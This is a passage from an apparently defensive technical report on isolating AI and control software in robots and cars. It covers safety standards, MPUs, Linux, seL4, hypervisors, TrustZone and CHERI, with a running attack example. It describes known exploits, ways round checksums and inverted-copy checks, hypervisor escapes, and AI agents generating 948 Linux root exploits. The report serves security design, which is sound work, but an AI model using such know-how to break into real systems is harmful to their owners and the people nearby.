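A compartment can be as large as a computer or as small as a library, and larger compartments generally share less with their neighbours. Two computers may share only a cable and a power supply. Virtual machines on one chip share a hypervisor and the main memory. Processes, which are separate running programs, also share an operating-system kernel. Libraries inside one process normally share all its memory, so a designer needs extra mechanisms to separate them.

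For the example robot, separate virtual machines would suit the assistant and the network service, because attackers can reach both easily and could otherwise escape through a flaw in a shared kernel. Perception and the planner could be two processes in a third virtual machine. They would communicate quickly, but an attacker who controlled one might reach the other through the kernel they share. A more cautious designer would give the planner its own virtual machine and accept some delay. Inside the network compartment, the parser that reads floor maps could have a small compartment of its own.

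Designers can also divide software by the data it handles. Lefeuvre and colleagues give the example of web servers that run the same code in several isolated workers. The robot could run two copies of its network service, one for the warehouse's fleet software and one for the manufacturer's cloud, so a break-in through one connection would not expose the other's data.

Containing some flaws requires very small compartments. Lefeuvre and colleagues mention Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, sometimes including its secret keys. The faulty code and the keys were inside the same library, so a boundary around the whole library would not have separated them.

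But each additional compartment brings more interfaces to secure. A system of *n* compartments has *n*(*n* − 1) possible one-way channels between them, which is 20 for five compartments, 90 for ten and 2,450 for fifty. Most can stay closed, but somebody has to decide which to open, and the code at the receiving end of each open channel must handle hostile input safely.

Finer boundaries also tend to be harder to defend, according to Lefeuvre and colleagues, because they cut through internal parts of a program that its developers never meant to expose. For example, an image decoder takes a file and returns a picture, and the receiver can check the picture's size and format. But two functions inside a route planner may pass each other memory addresses and half-finished results, which are much harder to check.

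The hardware of small microcontrollers also limits how software can be divided. Almatary (2022), in *CHERI compartmentalisation for embedded systems*, explains that several small operating systems use an MPU to isolate whole tasks or processes. Developers may have to redesign programs that are structured differently. The approach also scales poorly to tens or hundreds of compartments, partly because the processor must load a new set of address ranges each time it switches between them. On such a chip, developers could realistically divide the robot's motor software into two or three parts, but probably not a hundred.

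### Rebuilding separation inside a central vehicle computer

Central vehicle computers remove the separation that wiring provided in older cars. According to *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021), a white paper from the programming-tool maker TASKING, safety-critical and ordinary software on two cores of one chip can interfere with each other's data because they share memory.

Besides its own memory, each separate unit had its own processor time, power supply, clock, reset line and connection to the vehicle's network.

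Texas Instruments describes how its Jacinto vehicle chips restore some of these divisions. Like NVIDIA's IGX Thor, the chips have a safety island, which can keep working if the main part of the chip crashes or restarts. Elsewhere on the chip, hardware firewalls configured by software restrict which requests can pass along the internal connections.

Those settings make the new separation more fragile than the old. One wrong firewall setting can open a path between the cockpit and the driving software, a risk that doesn't exist when the two aren't connected. The old layout had weaknesses too. In the Jeep and the Nissan Leaf, infotainment and steering ran on separate computers, but researchers crossed from one to the other through the units that linked them.

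Some engineers also think that strict separation has gone too far. Wang and colleagues observe that cars commonly run infotainment and safety-critical driving functions on separate operating systems, and argue that this makes data and computing time harder to coordinate. They propose a common software layer that would serve driving functions, the manufacturer's services and untrusted third-party apps. This could avoid much duplicated work, but a serious flaw in the common layer could affect both driving and entertainment, so the layer would belong in the trusted computing base.

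### What standards and laws require

None of the main rules for cars and connected robots explicitly requires hardware separation between AI software and motion control. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, comes closest. It grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding).

If software of different safety levels shares a control unit, the developer must show freedom from interference. Haworth's *A question about ISO26262* (2017) quotes the standard's definition, which is that no failure in one element may cause a failure in another that could violate a safety requirement. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, lists three kinds of interference: corrupting memory, taking up or blocking processor time, and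 disrupting communication.

Partitioning is one way to meet this requirement. Electronic Design's *Protect Software Components From Interference In ISO 26262 Systems* notes that the standard permits it so that developers don't have to build every component to the highest level in the system. This can avoid a lot of work, since TASKING's example system has 136 components with no safety role. If developers instead build everything to the highest level, ZVEI considers further technical separation unnecessary. That would be difficult for a computer running an outside supplier's AI model because, ZVEI warns, developers often cannot find out how such "black-box" software was developed.

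ZVEI says that partitioned systems in ASIL C and D projects typically need a memory protection unit (MPU), while those in projects at lower levels may manage with software checks. An MPU is a circuit inside the processor, so this requirement doesn't call for a second computer. ISO 26262 isn't law, but ZVEI advises manufacturers to treat it as necessary because customers' contracts usually require it and a court may judge a product against it.

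The companion standard for cybersecurity, ISO/SAE 21434, is less specific about technology. ISO says it covers processes and risk management, and SAE International's *Road Vehicles* (2021) confirms that it does not prescribe technical solutions. A manufacturer might conclude from its risk analysis that the cockpit needs its own chip, or that a hypervisor is enough.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) has legal force in the countries that apply it. Its requirements correspond closely to ISO/SAE 21434, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. Before a new vehicle type can be approved, its maker must assess the risks from each element and from interactions between elements, then put proportionate protections in place.

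The regulation lists a threat very similar to the Leaf attack, in which an intruder gets around network separation through an unprotected gateway and sends CAN messages. The only remedy it lists is good practice in development, system design and integration. If a car has a dedicated environment for aftermarket apps, the maker must secure it, but the regulation doesn't require the maker to provide one. The regulation constrains a manufacturer more once it has committed to a design, because the authority must test a vehicle to verify that the documented protections are there. A maker that relies on a boundary in its risk assessment may therefore have to demonstrate it.

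If the example robot's maker sells it in the EU, the relevant cybersecurity law is the Cyber Resilience Act. The act excludes products covered by the EU's type-approval law for vehicles, but the robot isn't a road vehicle. The act requires manufacturers to limit attack surfaces, reduce the impact of incidents and protect essential functions even after an attack. Compartments would help with all three, but the act leaves the choice of method to the manufacturer. The act also lists hypervisors as "important" products, so it regulates companies that sell them, but it doesn't require a robot to have one.

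The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers, where technically feasible, to issue security updates separately from updates that change functions. This is easier if the exposed code is in a compartment they can replace by itself. According to the timeline in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and the whole act applies from 11 December 2027.

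### Why a safety partition may not stop an attacker

Engineers design many safety partitions to contain accidents, such as a stray write to memory or a bit that flips from 0 to 1. An attacker, however, can choose exactly what to write and keep trying until something works.

For protecting data without an MPU, ZVEI suggests, among other measures, storing each important value twice, the second time with every bit inverted. Suppose the example robot stores its speed limit in tenths of a metre per second. A limit of 1.5 m/s is 15, or 00001111 in binary, and the inverted copy is 11110000. If an accident changes either copy, they no longer match, and the software can stop the robot. But an attacker who can write to that memory can store 00011110, which is 3.0 m/s, along with its inverted copy, 11100001, and the check will pass.

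The same problem affects messages. ZVEI works through the design of a steering lock that must never engage while the car is moving. The lock depends on a speed reading from another control unit, so in ZVEI's guideline the software accepts a reading of zero only if the message carries a correct checksum and sequence number. These checks catch damaged, lost and repeated messages, but they do not prove who sent a message, because anyone who knows the formula for an ordinary checksum can calculate a correct one. Adding a secret key to the calculation would not help if an attacker had taken over the unit that sends the speed.

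An MPU is much stronger, since it blocks a forbidden write whether a bug or an attacker causes it. An attacker may still look for a flaw in the privileged software that sets the MPU's limits, though a random fault is unlikely to trigger such a flaw in a way that bypasses them.

A partition built for safety may also be in the wrong place for security. Freedom from interference concerns failures, so a partition can satisfy it and still let the assistant read passwords, because reading them causes no failure. ZVEI also notes that developers need not separate software of the same ASIL to meet the requirement. If the robot's designer followed the same approach and gave perception and the planner the same level, the two could share a compartment, even though perception processes whatever a stranger holds up to the camera.

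## Separating software with memory protection, kernels and hypervisors

Several kinds of hardware can enforce a designer's boundaries, and tracing one forbidden memory write through each shows how they differ. The example robot stores its speed limit of 1.5 m/s as the number 15. The motor microcontroller keeps the copy that limits the wheels, and the planner on the main chip keeps another to plan routes. An attacker who controls a different program wants to change 15 to 30. The outcome depends on which circuit checks the write and which software can change that circuit's settings.

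### An MPU on the motor microcontroller

The motor microcontroller runs two tasks under a small operating system. One reads messages from the main chip and the other drives the wheels. The attacker has found a flaw in the message reader and can run code there.

An MPU extends the single base and bound that Saltzer and Schroeder described. It holds a short list of address ranges, each with its own read, write and execute permissions. Before the message reader runs, the operating system loads ranges for the reader's code, its working data and a buffer for speed requests. The speed limit lies outside all of them. When the attacker's code tries to write 30 there, the MPU blocks the write and the limit stays at 15. The processor then jumps to the operating system's fault handler, which can restart the message reader or stop the robot.

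Arm's Cortex-M microcontrollers usually support 8 or 16 protected memory ranges. Chips based on RISC-V, an open processor design, have a similar circuit called physical memory protection (PMP), which supports up to 64. An attacker who takes over the operating system can normally load new ranges and then change the speed limit. PMP can prevent this because start-up software can lock a range until the chip next resets, and the lock applies even to the most privileged code. If the designer locks the speed limit as read-only, nobody can change it until the next reset, so maintenance staff need a restart even to lower it.

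### An MMU and processes on the main chip

The attacker now controls the voice assistant on the main chip and wants to change the planner's copy of the limit. The main chip has an MMU, which translates addresses as well as checking them. Each process has its own page table, a list that matches the program's addresses to real locations in memory, usually in 4-kilobyte pages.

If the planner stores its limit at address 50,000, the assistant can't change that limit by writing to address 50,000. The MMU looks up the address in the assistant's page table, which either maps it to the assistant's own memory or has no entry for it, causing a fault. The assistant can reach the planner's page only if the kernel adds a mapping to it.

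The attacker's next target is therefore the kernel, which writes every process's page tables. On most robots the kernel is Linux, which has more than 40 million lines of source code. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines, which would mean 40,000 to 120,000 bugs. Each machine runs only part of that code, and most bugs don't help an attacker.

In an October 2026 test, OpenAI's agents searched the 7% or so of the Linux kernel that mattered most for security and that ordinary users could reach, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). They listed 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours. After testing, the company had 948 separate flaws, each with a working exploit that turned an ordinary account into root, at an average cost of $1,279. A hijacked voice assistant also starts with an ordinary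 account on the machine.

OpenAI ran its exploits against a standard desktop system. A robot maker can leave unneeded drivers out of the kernel and block system calls that the assistant doesn't use, so some of the 948 exploits would fail on a well-configured robot. Even so, if Linux processes alone separate a voice assistant from the planner, an attacker can now cross that boundary for the price of a laptop. Fixes also take time. Linux maintainers had patched 61 of the flaws by the end of the ten-day project, and each robot maker then has to test and distribute the patches.

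### How seL4 controls access

A microkernel reduces the amount of code that can rewrite the page tables. It keeps only basic functions in the processor's privileged mode and runs drivers, file systems and network software as ordinary processes, so a flaw in the camera driver gives an attacker control of the driver's process rather than the kernel. Heiser estimates that a conventional kernel is about a thousand times the size of a microkernel. Small size is not enough, since he also points to critical flaws in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems built on microkernels.

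seL4 is an open-source microkernel of about 10,000 to 12,000 lines, which researchers in Sydney designed so that they could prove it correct mathematically. It is software, and it uses the same MMU as Linux to block forbidden writes. The main difference is in how it decides what may go into a page table.

In seL4, every right is a capability for one object, such as a page of memory, a thread or a communication channel. The kernel stores each program's capabilities in a table in kernel memory. Programs cannot write to this table, so they cannot forge an entry. A program can refer to a capability only by its position in the table, such as "slot 7", and the request fails if that slot is empty.

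When the hijacked assistant tries to write to the planner's page, the MMU raises a fault, as it would under Linux. The attacker can then ask the kernel to add that page to the assistant's page table, but the kernel requires a capability for the page, and the assistant has none. There is also no root account to break into. In CHERI processors, by contrast, the processor itself checks a capability at every memory access, and each capability can cover an area much smaller than a page.

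Two processes can likewise exchange data only if each holds a capability for the same channel or shared page. The example robot needs six one-way channels. Four run between compartments on the main chip, and the start-up program creates these along with the two that lead to the motor link. An attacker who compromises the assistant then has no channel to the network compartment.

seL4 also prevents one program from using up another's memory. At start-up, the kernel gives all the free memory to a first process, which divides it among the others. To create a thread or a page table, a process must hand some of its own share back to the kernel to store the necessary records. A hijacked assistant that creates thousands of threads will run out of memory without taking any from the planner. The process that granted a capability can also revoke it, which cancels every copy derived from it, so a supervising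 process could take away the assistant's memory and channels while the robot keeps driving. Protection of this kind is unusual. Lefeuvre and colleagues found very few compartment designs that try to guarantee availability, and suspect that the difficulty of recovering from failures puts developers off.

Processor time needs separate limits. A version of seL4 for mixed-criticality systems (MCS), which combine safety-critical and ordinary tasks, limits each task to a budget of processor time. In Heiser's example, an Ethernet driver may use 2 microseconds in every 10, or 20% of the processor. A budget of 5 milliseconds in every 20 would limit the robot's assistant to a quarter of one core, however much work an attacker gave it.

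Heiser adds that capabilities prevent confused deputy attacks, and he considers all mainstream operating systems vulnerable to them. Under Linux, a logging service might use its own broad rights to overwrite whatever file a caller names. Under seL4, the service can require the caller to supply a capability for the file, so the caller cannot use the service to change a file it has no right to change. Capabilities protect objects such as files, but they would not stop a hijacked perception stack from sending the planner a false floor map.

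### What the seL4 proofs cover

The central proof shows that the kernel is functionally correct, meaning that its C code handles every request exactly as the developers' specification requires. A program called Isabelle/HOL checks each step. The proof rules out whole classes of error, including the buffer overflows that attackers commonly use to take over a kernel. The original work took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. According to Heiser, the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a kernel with a specification ten times as long would need about a hundred times the work.

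A kernel could follow its specification and still be insecure if the specification were bad. seL4's developers therefore also proved that the specification enforces integrity, availability and confidentiality, provided the designer has distributed the capabilities correctly. If the start-up program mistakenly gives the assistant write access to the planner's page, seL4 will allow the write. For some configurations, a further proof covers a start-up program that sets up capabilities from a written description.

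The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since 2009. This is the project's own count, but it is consistent with the project's recent release notes, where the security flaws listed fall outside what the proofs cover.

Which properties of seL4 have been proved depends on the chip. The computers in robots such as the Unitree G1 mostly use 64-bit Arm processors. The verification company Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for that architecture in the second half of 2026, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, having already proved functional correctness and integrity. The Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists NVIDIA's Jetson TX2, an older robot module, as the platform for these proofs, but does not list the newer Jetson Orin or Thor.

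Three gaps matter for a robot:

- **Multicore use.** The proofs apply to a kernel running on one core, while the Jetson Thor has 14. Work is in progress on a design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core.
- **Time budgets.** Proofcraft proved the MCS version functionally correct on RISC-V in 2026 and is still adapting the proof to 64-bit Arm.
- **Compiled code.** Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists proofs that the compiled program matches the C code for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V. On 64-bit Arm, the compiler remains part of the trusted computing base.

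### What the proofs assume

Every proof about a kernel depends on assumptions. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that the seL4 proofs assume the correctness of about 340 lines of Arm assembly code, 1,200 lines of boot code, the handling of the processor's caches and the hardware itself. The proofs also assume that devices with DMA are absent or behave properly, which is not guaranteed in a robot with an accelerator. In *seL4 as a CPU Driver*, Meier and Liu (2024) argue that this no longer matches real hardware, and describe modern systems-on-chip as "distributed systems of untrustworthy firmware".

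Hardware flaws can break the isolation even when the proofs are correct. In a Rowhammer attack, for instance, a program reads some memory cells so rapidly that bits change in neighbouring cells. In principle, an attacker could use this to alter the planner's speed limit without writing to its address. A kernel or hypervisor cannot rule this out by controlling page tables, although memory makers have added countermeasures.

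Timing is another gap in this separation, because a program can sometimes learn about another program's secrets by measuring how long its own memory accesses take when both use the same caches. Sison (2026) cites earlier tests in which none of the x86 and Arm chips tested provided a way to clear all the traces that one program leaves in a core for the next to measure. This threatens the robot's keys more than its speed limit, because timing lets an attacker infer data but not change it.

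Two releases in 2026 show how these assumptions can fail. *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (seL4 Foundation, July 2026) fixed a cache-handling fault that could crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm chips, even in verified configurations. To exploit it, an attacker needed capabilities that the project's two standard system-building tools don't give to components. The release also fixed a flaw in unverified x86 code that let a malicious virtual machine, together with the program managing it, run code inside the kernel. Version 17.0.0 fixed further problems outside the proofs, several of which Anthropic had reported.

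The verified part of seL4 has held up very well, but a robot maker may want to use the unverified part. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) describes a fix for a kernel crash on Arm chips that used both virtual machines and multiple cores, and a modern robot computer would probably need both. A maker that advertises seL4 should therefore specify the chip, the number of cores and the kernel options, since those determine which proofs apply.

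seL4 is already in commercial vehicles. The Chinese carmaker NIO has used it since 2024, starting with the ONVO L60, and it has also flown on experimental aircraft. Heiser, who helped create the kernel, acknowledges that it is hard to use because it comes without a file system, networking or drivers. Most successful projects have worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates from their university. His group's LionsOS supplies many of the missing parts, including an Ethernet driver of 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux version. Few robot makers would rewrite an entire AI subsystem this way. They could instead run Linux and its drivers inside a virtual machine on top of seL4, which makes seL4 the core of a hypervisor.

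### Hypervisors and two stages of translation

A hypervisor must confine a whole operating system, even if an attacker has taken over its kernel. It does this with a second set of page tables. The guest operating system's tables translate a program's address into what the guest uses as a physical address. The hypervisor's tables, which the guest cannot see or change, then translate that into the actual physical address.

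In the example robot, the assistant's Linux guest has 2 GB of memory, which it addresses as 0 to 2 GB. The hypervisor has placed this memory at 6 to 8 GB on the chip, so the guest's 1 GB address corresponds to 7 GB on the chip. The planner's virtual machine occupies 4 to 6 GB, and its speed limit is stored at 5 GB. An attacker with root in the assistant's guest can rewrite the guest's page tables to point at 5 GB. But the hypervisor's second-stage table for this guest stops at 2 GB, so it has no entry for that address and a write there causes a fault. The 948 Linux exploits would give the attacker control of the guest but would not by themselves provide a way out of it.

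To escape a virtual machine, an attacker needs a flaw in something the guest can contact. Guests usually share storage, a network connection and a display, so they must send requests to software outside their own virtual machine. QNX's *Hypervisor security* describes such an arrangement in a product for vehicles. The QNX hypervisor extends the company's Neutrino microkernel, and its "host" includes the hypervisor and supporting services, such as one that handles files for the guests. A buyer must trust those services as well as the microkernel.

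A hypervisor escape occurs when an attacker in one guest takes control of the hypervisor or the host. Published flaws in vehicle software have come close to this. For example, GCVE (2025) lists a memory error in Qualcomm's QNX-based automotive platform that occurs while the platform processes a request from a "GVM", a common abbreviation for guest virtual machine. The flaw affects several Snapdragon chips for cars, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rated its potential technical impact as total but recorded no exploitation. The entry places the fault in Qualcomm's platform, so it is not evidence of a flaw in QNX's microkernel, and it does not describe an attack on a car.

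Serdyuk (2022), in *Back connect to the connected car*, reported that a flaw in a service that collected crash data let an attacker run code as root in a Linux guest on the ICAS1, one of the main computers in a production car, Volkswagen's ID.3. Together with a break-in to the infotainment system, the flaw put location, microphone and video data at risk. To control another guest, the attacker would still have had to get past the hypervisor, unless that guest accepted harmful messages from the compromised one.

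In 2026 a researcher disclosed Januscape, a flaw in KVM, the widely used hypervisor built into Linux, and reported that a malicious guest could use it to take control of the host. Januscape was not an attack on a vehicle, but the newsletter automotivecloudwatch argues that such a flaw disqualifies KVM from separating functions at ASIL D, even after a patch. That may be too strict as a general rule, since every hypervisor has bugs and seL4's x86 code had an escape the same year. The newsletter's argument about size is more persuasive. KVM makes the Linux kernel part of the trusted computing base, so putting the assistant in a KVM guest still means trusting a very large kernel.

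### A separate chip

None of these attacks on the main chip can directly access the copy of the speed limit in the motor microcontroller. The two chips share no memory, so no page table on the main chip can map the microcontroller's memory. The attacker can only send a message over the cable, and the write happens only if code on the microcontroller performs it.

A separate chip therefore protects the limit even if a kernel or hypervisor on the main chip fails, and Rowhammer cannot reach its memory. The protection is lost if the main chip can replace the microcontroller's software without a signature check, as in the Jeep attack, or if the message reader has a memory error, as in the Nissan Leaf. An MPU on the microcontroller would limit the damage from a memory error, so a careful designer would use both a separate chip and an MPU.

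Putting two computers on separate hardware does little to protect a service that trusts everything on the internal network between them. At the Pwn2Own Automotive contest in 2024, David Berard and Vincent Dehors combined two flaws to get from a Tesla's mobile network card, which runs its own Linux system, into the car's infotainment system (Sembera, *Breaking Into Tesla’s IVI System*, 2024). One flaw in the card let an attacker who could already run code there assign internal network addresses to the mobile connection, which exposed services that Tesla had intended only for the car's internal network (Zero Day Initiative, *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Model S Iris Modem QCMAP_ConnectionManager Improper Input Validation Sandbox Escape*, 2025). Tesla fixed this flaw in firmware 2024.8.

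### Why trusted execution environments often face the wrong way

Many robot chips also include Arm TrustZone, which divides the chip into a normal world, which runs Linux and its applications, and a secure world, which runs a small trusted operating system. Each memory request carries a mark indicating its world, and filters block normal-world requests for secure memory. The secure world is a poor place for risky software because it can reach the memory of both worlds.

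If the assistant and the planner both run in the normal world, TrustZone does not block the forbidden write, so the MMU or the hypervisor has to. Moving the assistant into the secure world could increase the risk, because an attacker who took over the assistant and then the trusted operating system could write to the planner's memory, and Linux could not prevent it.

Trusted execution environments are designed to protect the code inside them from the rest of the system. *SoK: Hardware-supported Trusted Execution Environments* (Schneider, Masti and colleagues, 2022) compares designs from several chip makers and universities. The attackers these designs guard against include the operating system itself, which controls memory and scheduling. This protection suits a cloud customer who doesn't trust the cloud company's software. A robot's designer has the opposite problem with the assistant and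 needs to protect everything else from the code inside the compartment.

The designer could instead leave the AI software in the normal world and move the speed limit, with the code that applies it, into the secure world. But TrustZone provides only two worlds, so that code would share the secure world with the robot's keys unless the chip can subdivide it, as some newer Arm designs can. In many other trusted execution environments, an attacker who controls the operating system can stop the protected code from running. This would not expose the keys, but a motor controller that stops at the wrong moment could cause a crash. A separate microcontroller is therefore the better choice for controlling the wheels.

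Trusted execution environments are still useful for three jobs in the robot. They can securely store the key that identifies the robot to the manufacturer's cloud. They can keep an outside supplier's model secret from the robot's other software, if the accelerator that runs the model is protected too. They can also help prove which software the robot started with. In the method Schneider and colleagues describe, each piece of start-up software calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of the next piece before running it, and the chip signs the results for a remote server to check. The warehouse's fleet software could then refuse a robot with altered software. The fingerprints would not reveal an assistant hijacked after start-up, because the recorded values would be unchanged.

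The security guarantees of most commercial designs also exclude side-channel attacks, such as those based on timing. A key that must stay secret from a determined intruder on the same processor may be safer in a separate security chip.

### The mechanisms compared

The compartment counts in this table are a practical guide for a robot or car, since the technical maximum varies by chip. The trust models come from Lefeuvre and colleagues.

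| Mechanism | Smallest unit | Number of compartments | Trust model | Trusted computing base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPU or PMP | An address range, as small as 32 bytes on many Arm chips | A few at a time | Sandbox or mutual distrust between tasks | The processor, start-up code and the small operating system that sets the ranges |
| MMU with Linux processes | A page, usually 4 kilobytes | Hundreds | Mutual distrust between processes, all of which trust the kernel | The processor, start-up code and the Linux kernel |
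| MMU with seL4 | A page, or one kernel object such as a channel | Hundreds, limited mainly by memory | Mutual distrust between processes | The processor, start-up code, about 10,000 lines of largely verified kernel, and the program that hands out capabilities |
| Hypervisor | A virtual machine, usually with its own operating system | Typically two to ten | Mutual distrust between guests, all of which trust the hypervisor | The processor, firmware, the hypervisor and its host services |
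| Arm TrustZone | A world | Two, or more if the chip can subdivide the secure world | Safebox for the secure world | The processor, firmware and the trusted operating system |
| Separate chip | A whole computer | One per chip | Mutual distrust, if each side checks the other's messages | For each chip, its own hardware and software, including the code that reads messages and accepts updates |

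## Separating software with CHERI capabilities

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) stores the limits on a program's memory access in the program's own pointers, whereas an MPU or a page table keeps them in a list that privileged software maintains. The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International developed CHERI with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency, and engineers have since built it into versions of Arm and RISC-V processors.

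### What a capability contains

A plain pointer is a number that represents a memory address. A program can add to it, overwrite part of it or make one up, and the processor will use the result if the MPU or page table allows that address. In software fully compiled for CHERI, every pointer is instead a capability, which contains an address, the bounds of the memory it covers, permissions such as read, write and execute, and a validity tag.

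The tag is a single bit that the hardware stores where no program can address it. Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, explains that the hardware clears the tag whenever a program writes ordinary data over a capability. An attacker who writes the exact bits of a valid capability therefore gets a value without a tag, which the processor won't accept as a pointer. The rest of the capability fits into 128 bits on a 64-bit processor, or 64 bits on a 32-bit microcontroller, so every pointer doubles in size.

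Before each read, write or jump, the processor checks the capability's tag, permissions and bounds. If any check fails, the processor traps, stopping the program at that instruction and handing control to a fault handler.

These checks catch mistakes that an MPU misses, because an MPU checks only whether the program may use an address. Microsoft's *What's the smallest variety of CHERI?* describes a program that may write to both its stack, which holds its functions' working data, and its heap, from which it requests memory as it runs. If a faulty calculation moves a heap pointer into the stack, an MPU allows a write through it, but a CHERI processor traps the write because the pointer's bounds cover only one heap object.

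### Rights that can shrink but never grow

When a CHERI machine starts, its start-up software holds capabilities that together cover all of memory. Every other capability descends from these. A program can copy a capability, narrow its bounds or remove permissions, but no instruction widens the bounds or restores a permission. If a program derives capability *d* from capability *c*, then:

- lower bound of *d* ≥ lower bound of *c*
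- upper bound of *d* ≤ upper bound of *c*
- permissions of *d* ⊆ permissions of *c*

A compartment can therefore gain access to more memory only if another compartment, or the trusted software, passes it a capability.

Researchers have proved this rule for the instruction set of Morello, Arm's experimental CHERI processor, using the same proof-checking program that seL4's developers used. The proof covers a 62,000-line specification, according to Light Blue Touchpaper. The work exposed three mistakes that would have broken the rule, and Arm corrected them before manufacturing the chip. The proof does not show that Morello's circuits follow the specification, and it assumes that the software managing the page tables is correct. *VeriCHERI* (2024) applies formal verification to the circuit design of a small CHERI processor.

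### Lending a 4,096-byte buffer

Suppose the example robot's main chip has CHERI, and the designer adds a channel that lets perception see the planned route. The planner keeps the route in a 4,096-byte buffer that starts at address 20,480, so its last byte is at 24,575. The planner copies its capability for the buffer, removes the write permission from the copy and passes the copy to perception. An attacker who has taken over perception then tries to misuse it:

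| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the byte at 24,575 | Succeeds |
| Read the next byte, at 24,576 | Traps, because the address is out of bounds |
| Write to the byte at 20,480 | Traps, because the capability has no write permission |
| Widen the bounds to 8,192 bytes | Produces a capability without a valid tag, which traps when used |
| Turn the number 24,576 into a pointer | Produces a pointer without a tag, which traps when used |

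An MMU could also have blocked the second read, since this buffer fills exactly one page, but only after the kernel changed perception's page table. With CHERI, the planner can make the restricted copy itself, and it could lend 100 bytes just as easily. CHERI's precision is slightly limited. In Microsoft's design for microcontrollers, bounds are exact to the byte for objects of up to 510 bytes, but larger objects may need padding.

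The loan could still give perception more access than intended. If the buffer contains a capability for a list of waypoints, perception can load that capability and use it to change the list, even though the buffer itself is read-only. Perception could also save its copy of the buffer's capability and keep reading the buffer after the planner has put other data there.

*CHERIoT RTOS* (Amar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to limit a lent capability in CHERIoT, the version of CHERI for microcontrollers. The lender of a read-only capability can remove a further permission, so that anything the borrower loads through that capability is also read-only. The lender can also restrict the loan to a single call. The borrower can then store the capability only on its stack, which trusted software erases when the call ends.

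### Memory safety is not the same as compartments

Recompiling a C program for CHERI makes it memory-safe, so its pointers can't reach outside the objects they belong to. This alone could prevent many attacks. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Arm releases experimental CHERI-enabled Morello board* cites estimates that CHERI would stop at least 67% of past Microsoft vulnerabilities and 74% of those in a set of open-source desktop software.

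Recompiling doesn't divide the program into compartments, however. On a microcontroller without other protection, all the code can still call any function and use any shared variable. *CompartOS* (Almatary, Dodson and colleagues, 2022) tested a known flaw in the network software of FreeRTOS, a widely used operating system for microcontrollers. Without protection, an attacker could exploit the flaw to run code and perhaps take control of a car's steering. After recompilation for CHERI, the processor blocked the attack with a trap, but the trap halted the whole system. When the software was also divided into compartments, only the network software had to restart. On a moving machine, memory safety alone may therefore prevent a takeover but still let an attacker choose when to halt the system.

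Compartments can also limit attacks that don't exploit a memory error. In 2024, an attacker hid malicious code in liblzma, a compression library, to compromise OpenSSH on some Linux systems. Amar and colleagues argue that CHERIoT would make such an attack very hard, because a compression library in its own compartment couldn't reach the encryption library's memory. Their argument is based on reasoning about a past case, not on a test. The same concern applies to any robot that runs an outside supplier's code.

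CHERI's compartments are less developed than its memory safety. *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), a study for the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), found that most CHERI research had concentrated on memory safety.

### CompartOS, an early design for embedded systems

CompartOS makes each source file or library in existing software a compartment. At start-up, a trusted loader gives each compartment its own table of capabilities. For each permitted call between compartments, the loader adds a small piece of read-only code that switches from the caller's table to the receiver's, then back again after the call. The processor doesn't have to enter a kernel or load new address ranges, as it would with an MPU. CompartOS ran more than 50 compartments in one test.

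Almatary and colleagues also applied CompartOS to an existing demonstration of a car's control unit, running on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure to behave like a new processor. One compartment decoded CAN messages for the brakes and steering, and had to finish within a 50-millisecond cycle. It contained a memory error that an attacker could use to run code and, for example, stop the unit from reading the brake pedal. CHERI trapped the attack, and the researchers compared ways to recover:

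| Response | Time | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the message and return an error | 30 microseconds | Repeated attacks can use up memory, because the compartment doesn't release its buffers |
| Drop the message and release the buffer | 60 microseconds | Needs about ten lines of code written for this compartment |
| Reset the compartment's data | 83 microseconds | Suits only a simple compartment that keeps nothing between messages |
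| Restart the whole unit | At least 2 seconds | Stops the brake and steering functions meanwhile |

The network software took a second to restart, although the driving functions kept working. The tests also included a hostile compartment, such as a hijacked music player. The system could disable it in 22 microseconds, but took 14.4 milliseconds to catch the compartment's first forbidden action, more than a quarter of the 50-millisecond cycle. These results show that fast recovery is possible on an FPGA demonstration, but not how a real car would behave.

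### A call between two CHERIoT compartments

CHERIoT suits chips like the example robot's motor microcontroller. Suppose the robot's message reader and wheel driver are now CHERIoT compartments, and the attacker again controls the message reader. The message reader has no capability for the stored speed limit, so it can only call the wheel driver's "set speed" function.

Every such call goes through the switcher, a small trusted program. The call works as follows:

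1. The message reader puts the requested speed and direction into registers, the processor's small internal storage slots. It then jumps to the switcher through a sealed entry point, a capability that lets it jump to one place but not read or change the code there.
2. It also passes the switcher a sealed capability that identifies "set speed". The message reader can hold this capability but can't alter it, so it can't jump into the middle of the wheel driver's code. Only the switcher can unseal it.
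3. The switcher looks up the wheel driver's code, data and stack requirements. It saves the message reader's return address and stack position on a separate trusted stack, which neither compartment can access.
4. The switcher gives the wheel driver only the unused part of the current stack and fills that part with zeros. The wheel driver can't read the message reader's working data.
5. The switcher clears every register that doesn't hold an argument. A capability left in a register would otherwise give the wheel driver access that nobody meant to grant.
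6. The wheel driver runs with its own rights, checks the requested speed against the limit and sets the motors.
7. On return, the switcher erases the stack that the wheel driver used and clears all registers except those holding the result. It then restores the message reader's own capabilities and resumes it.

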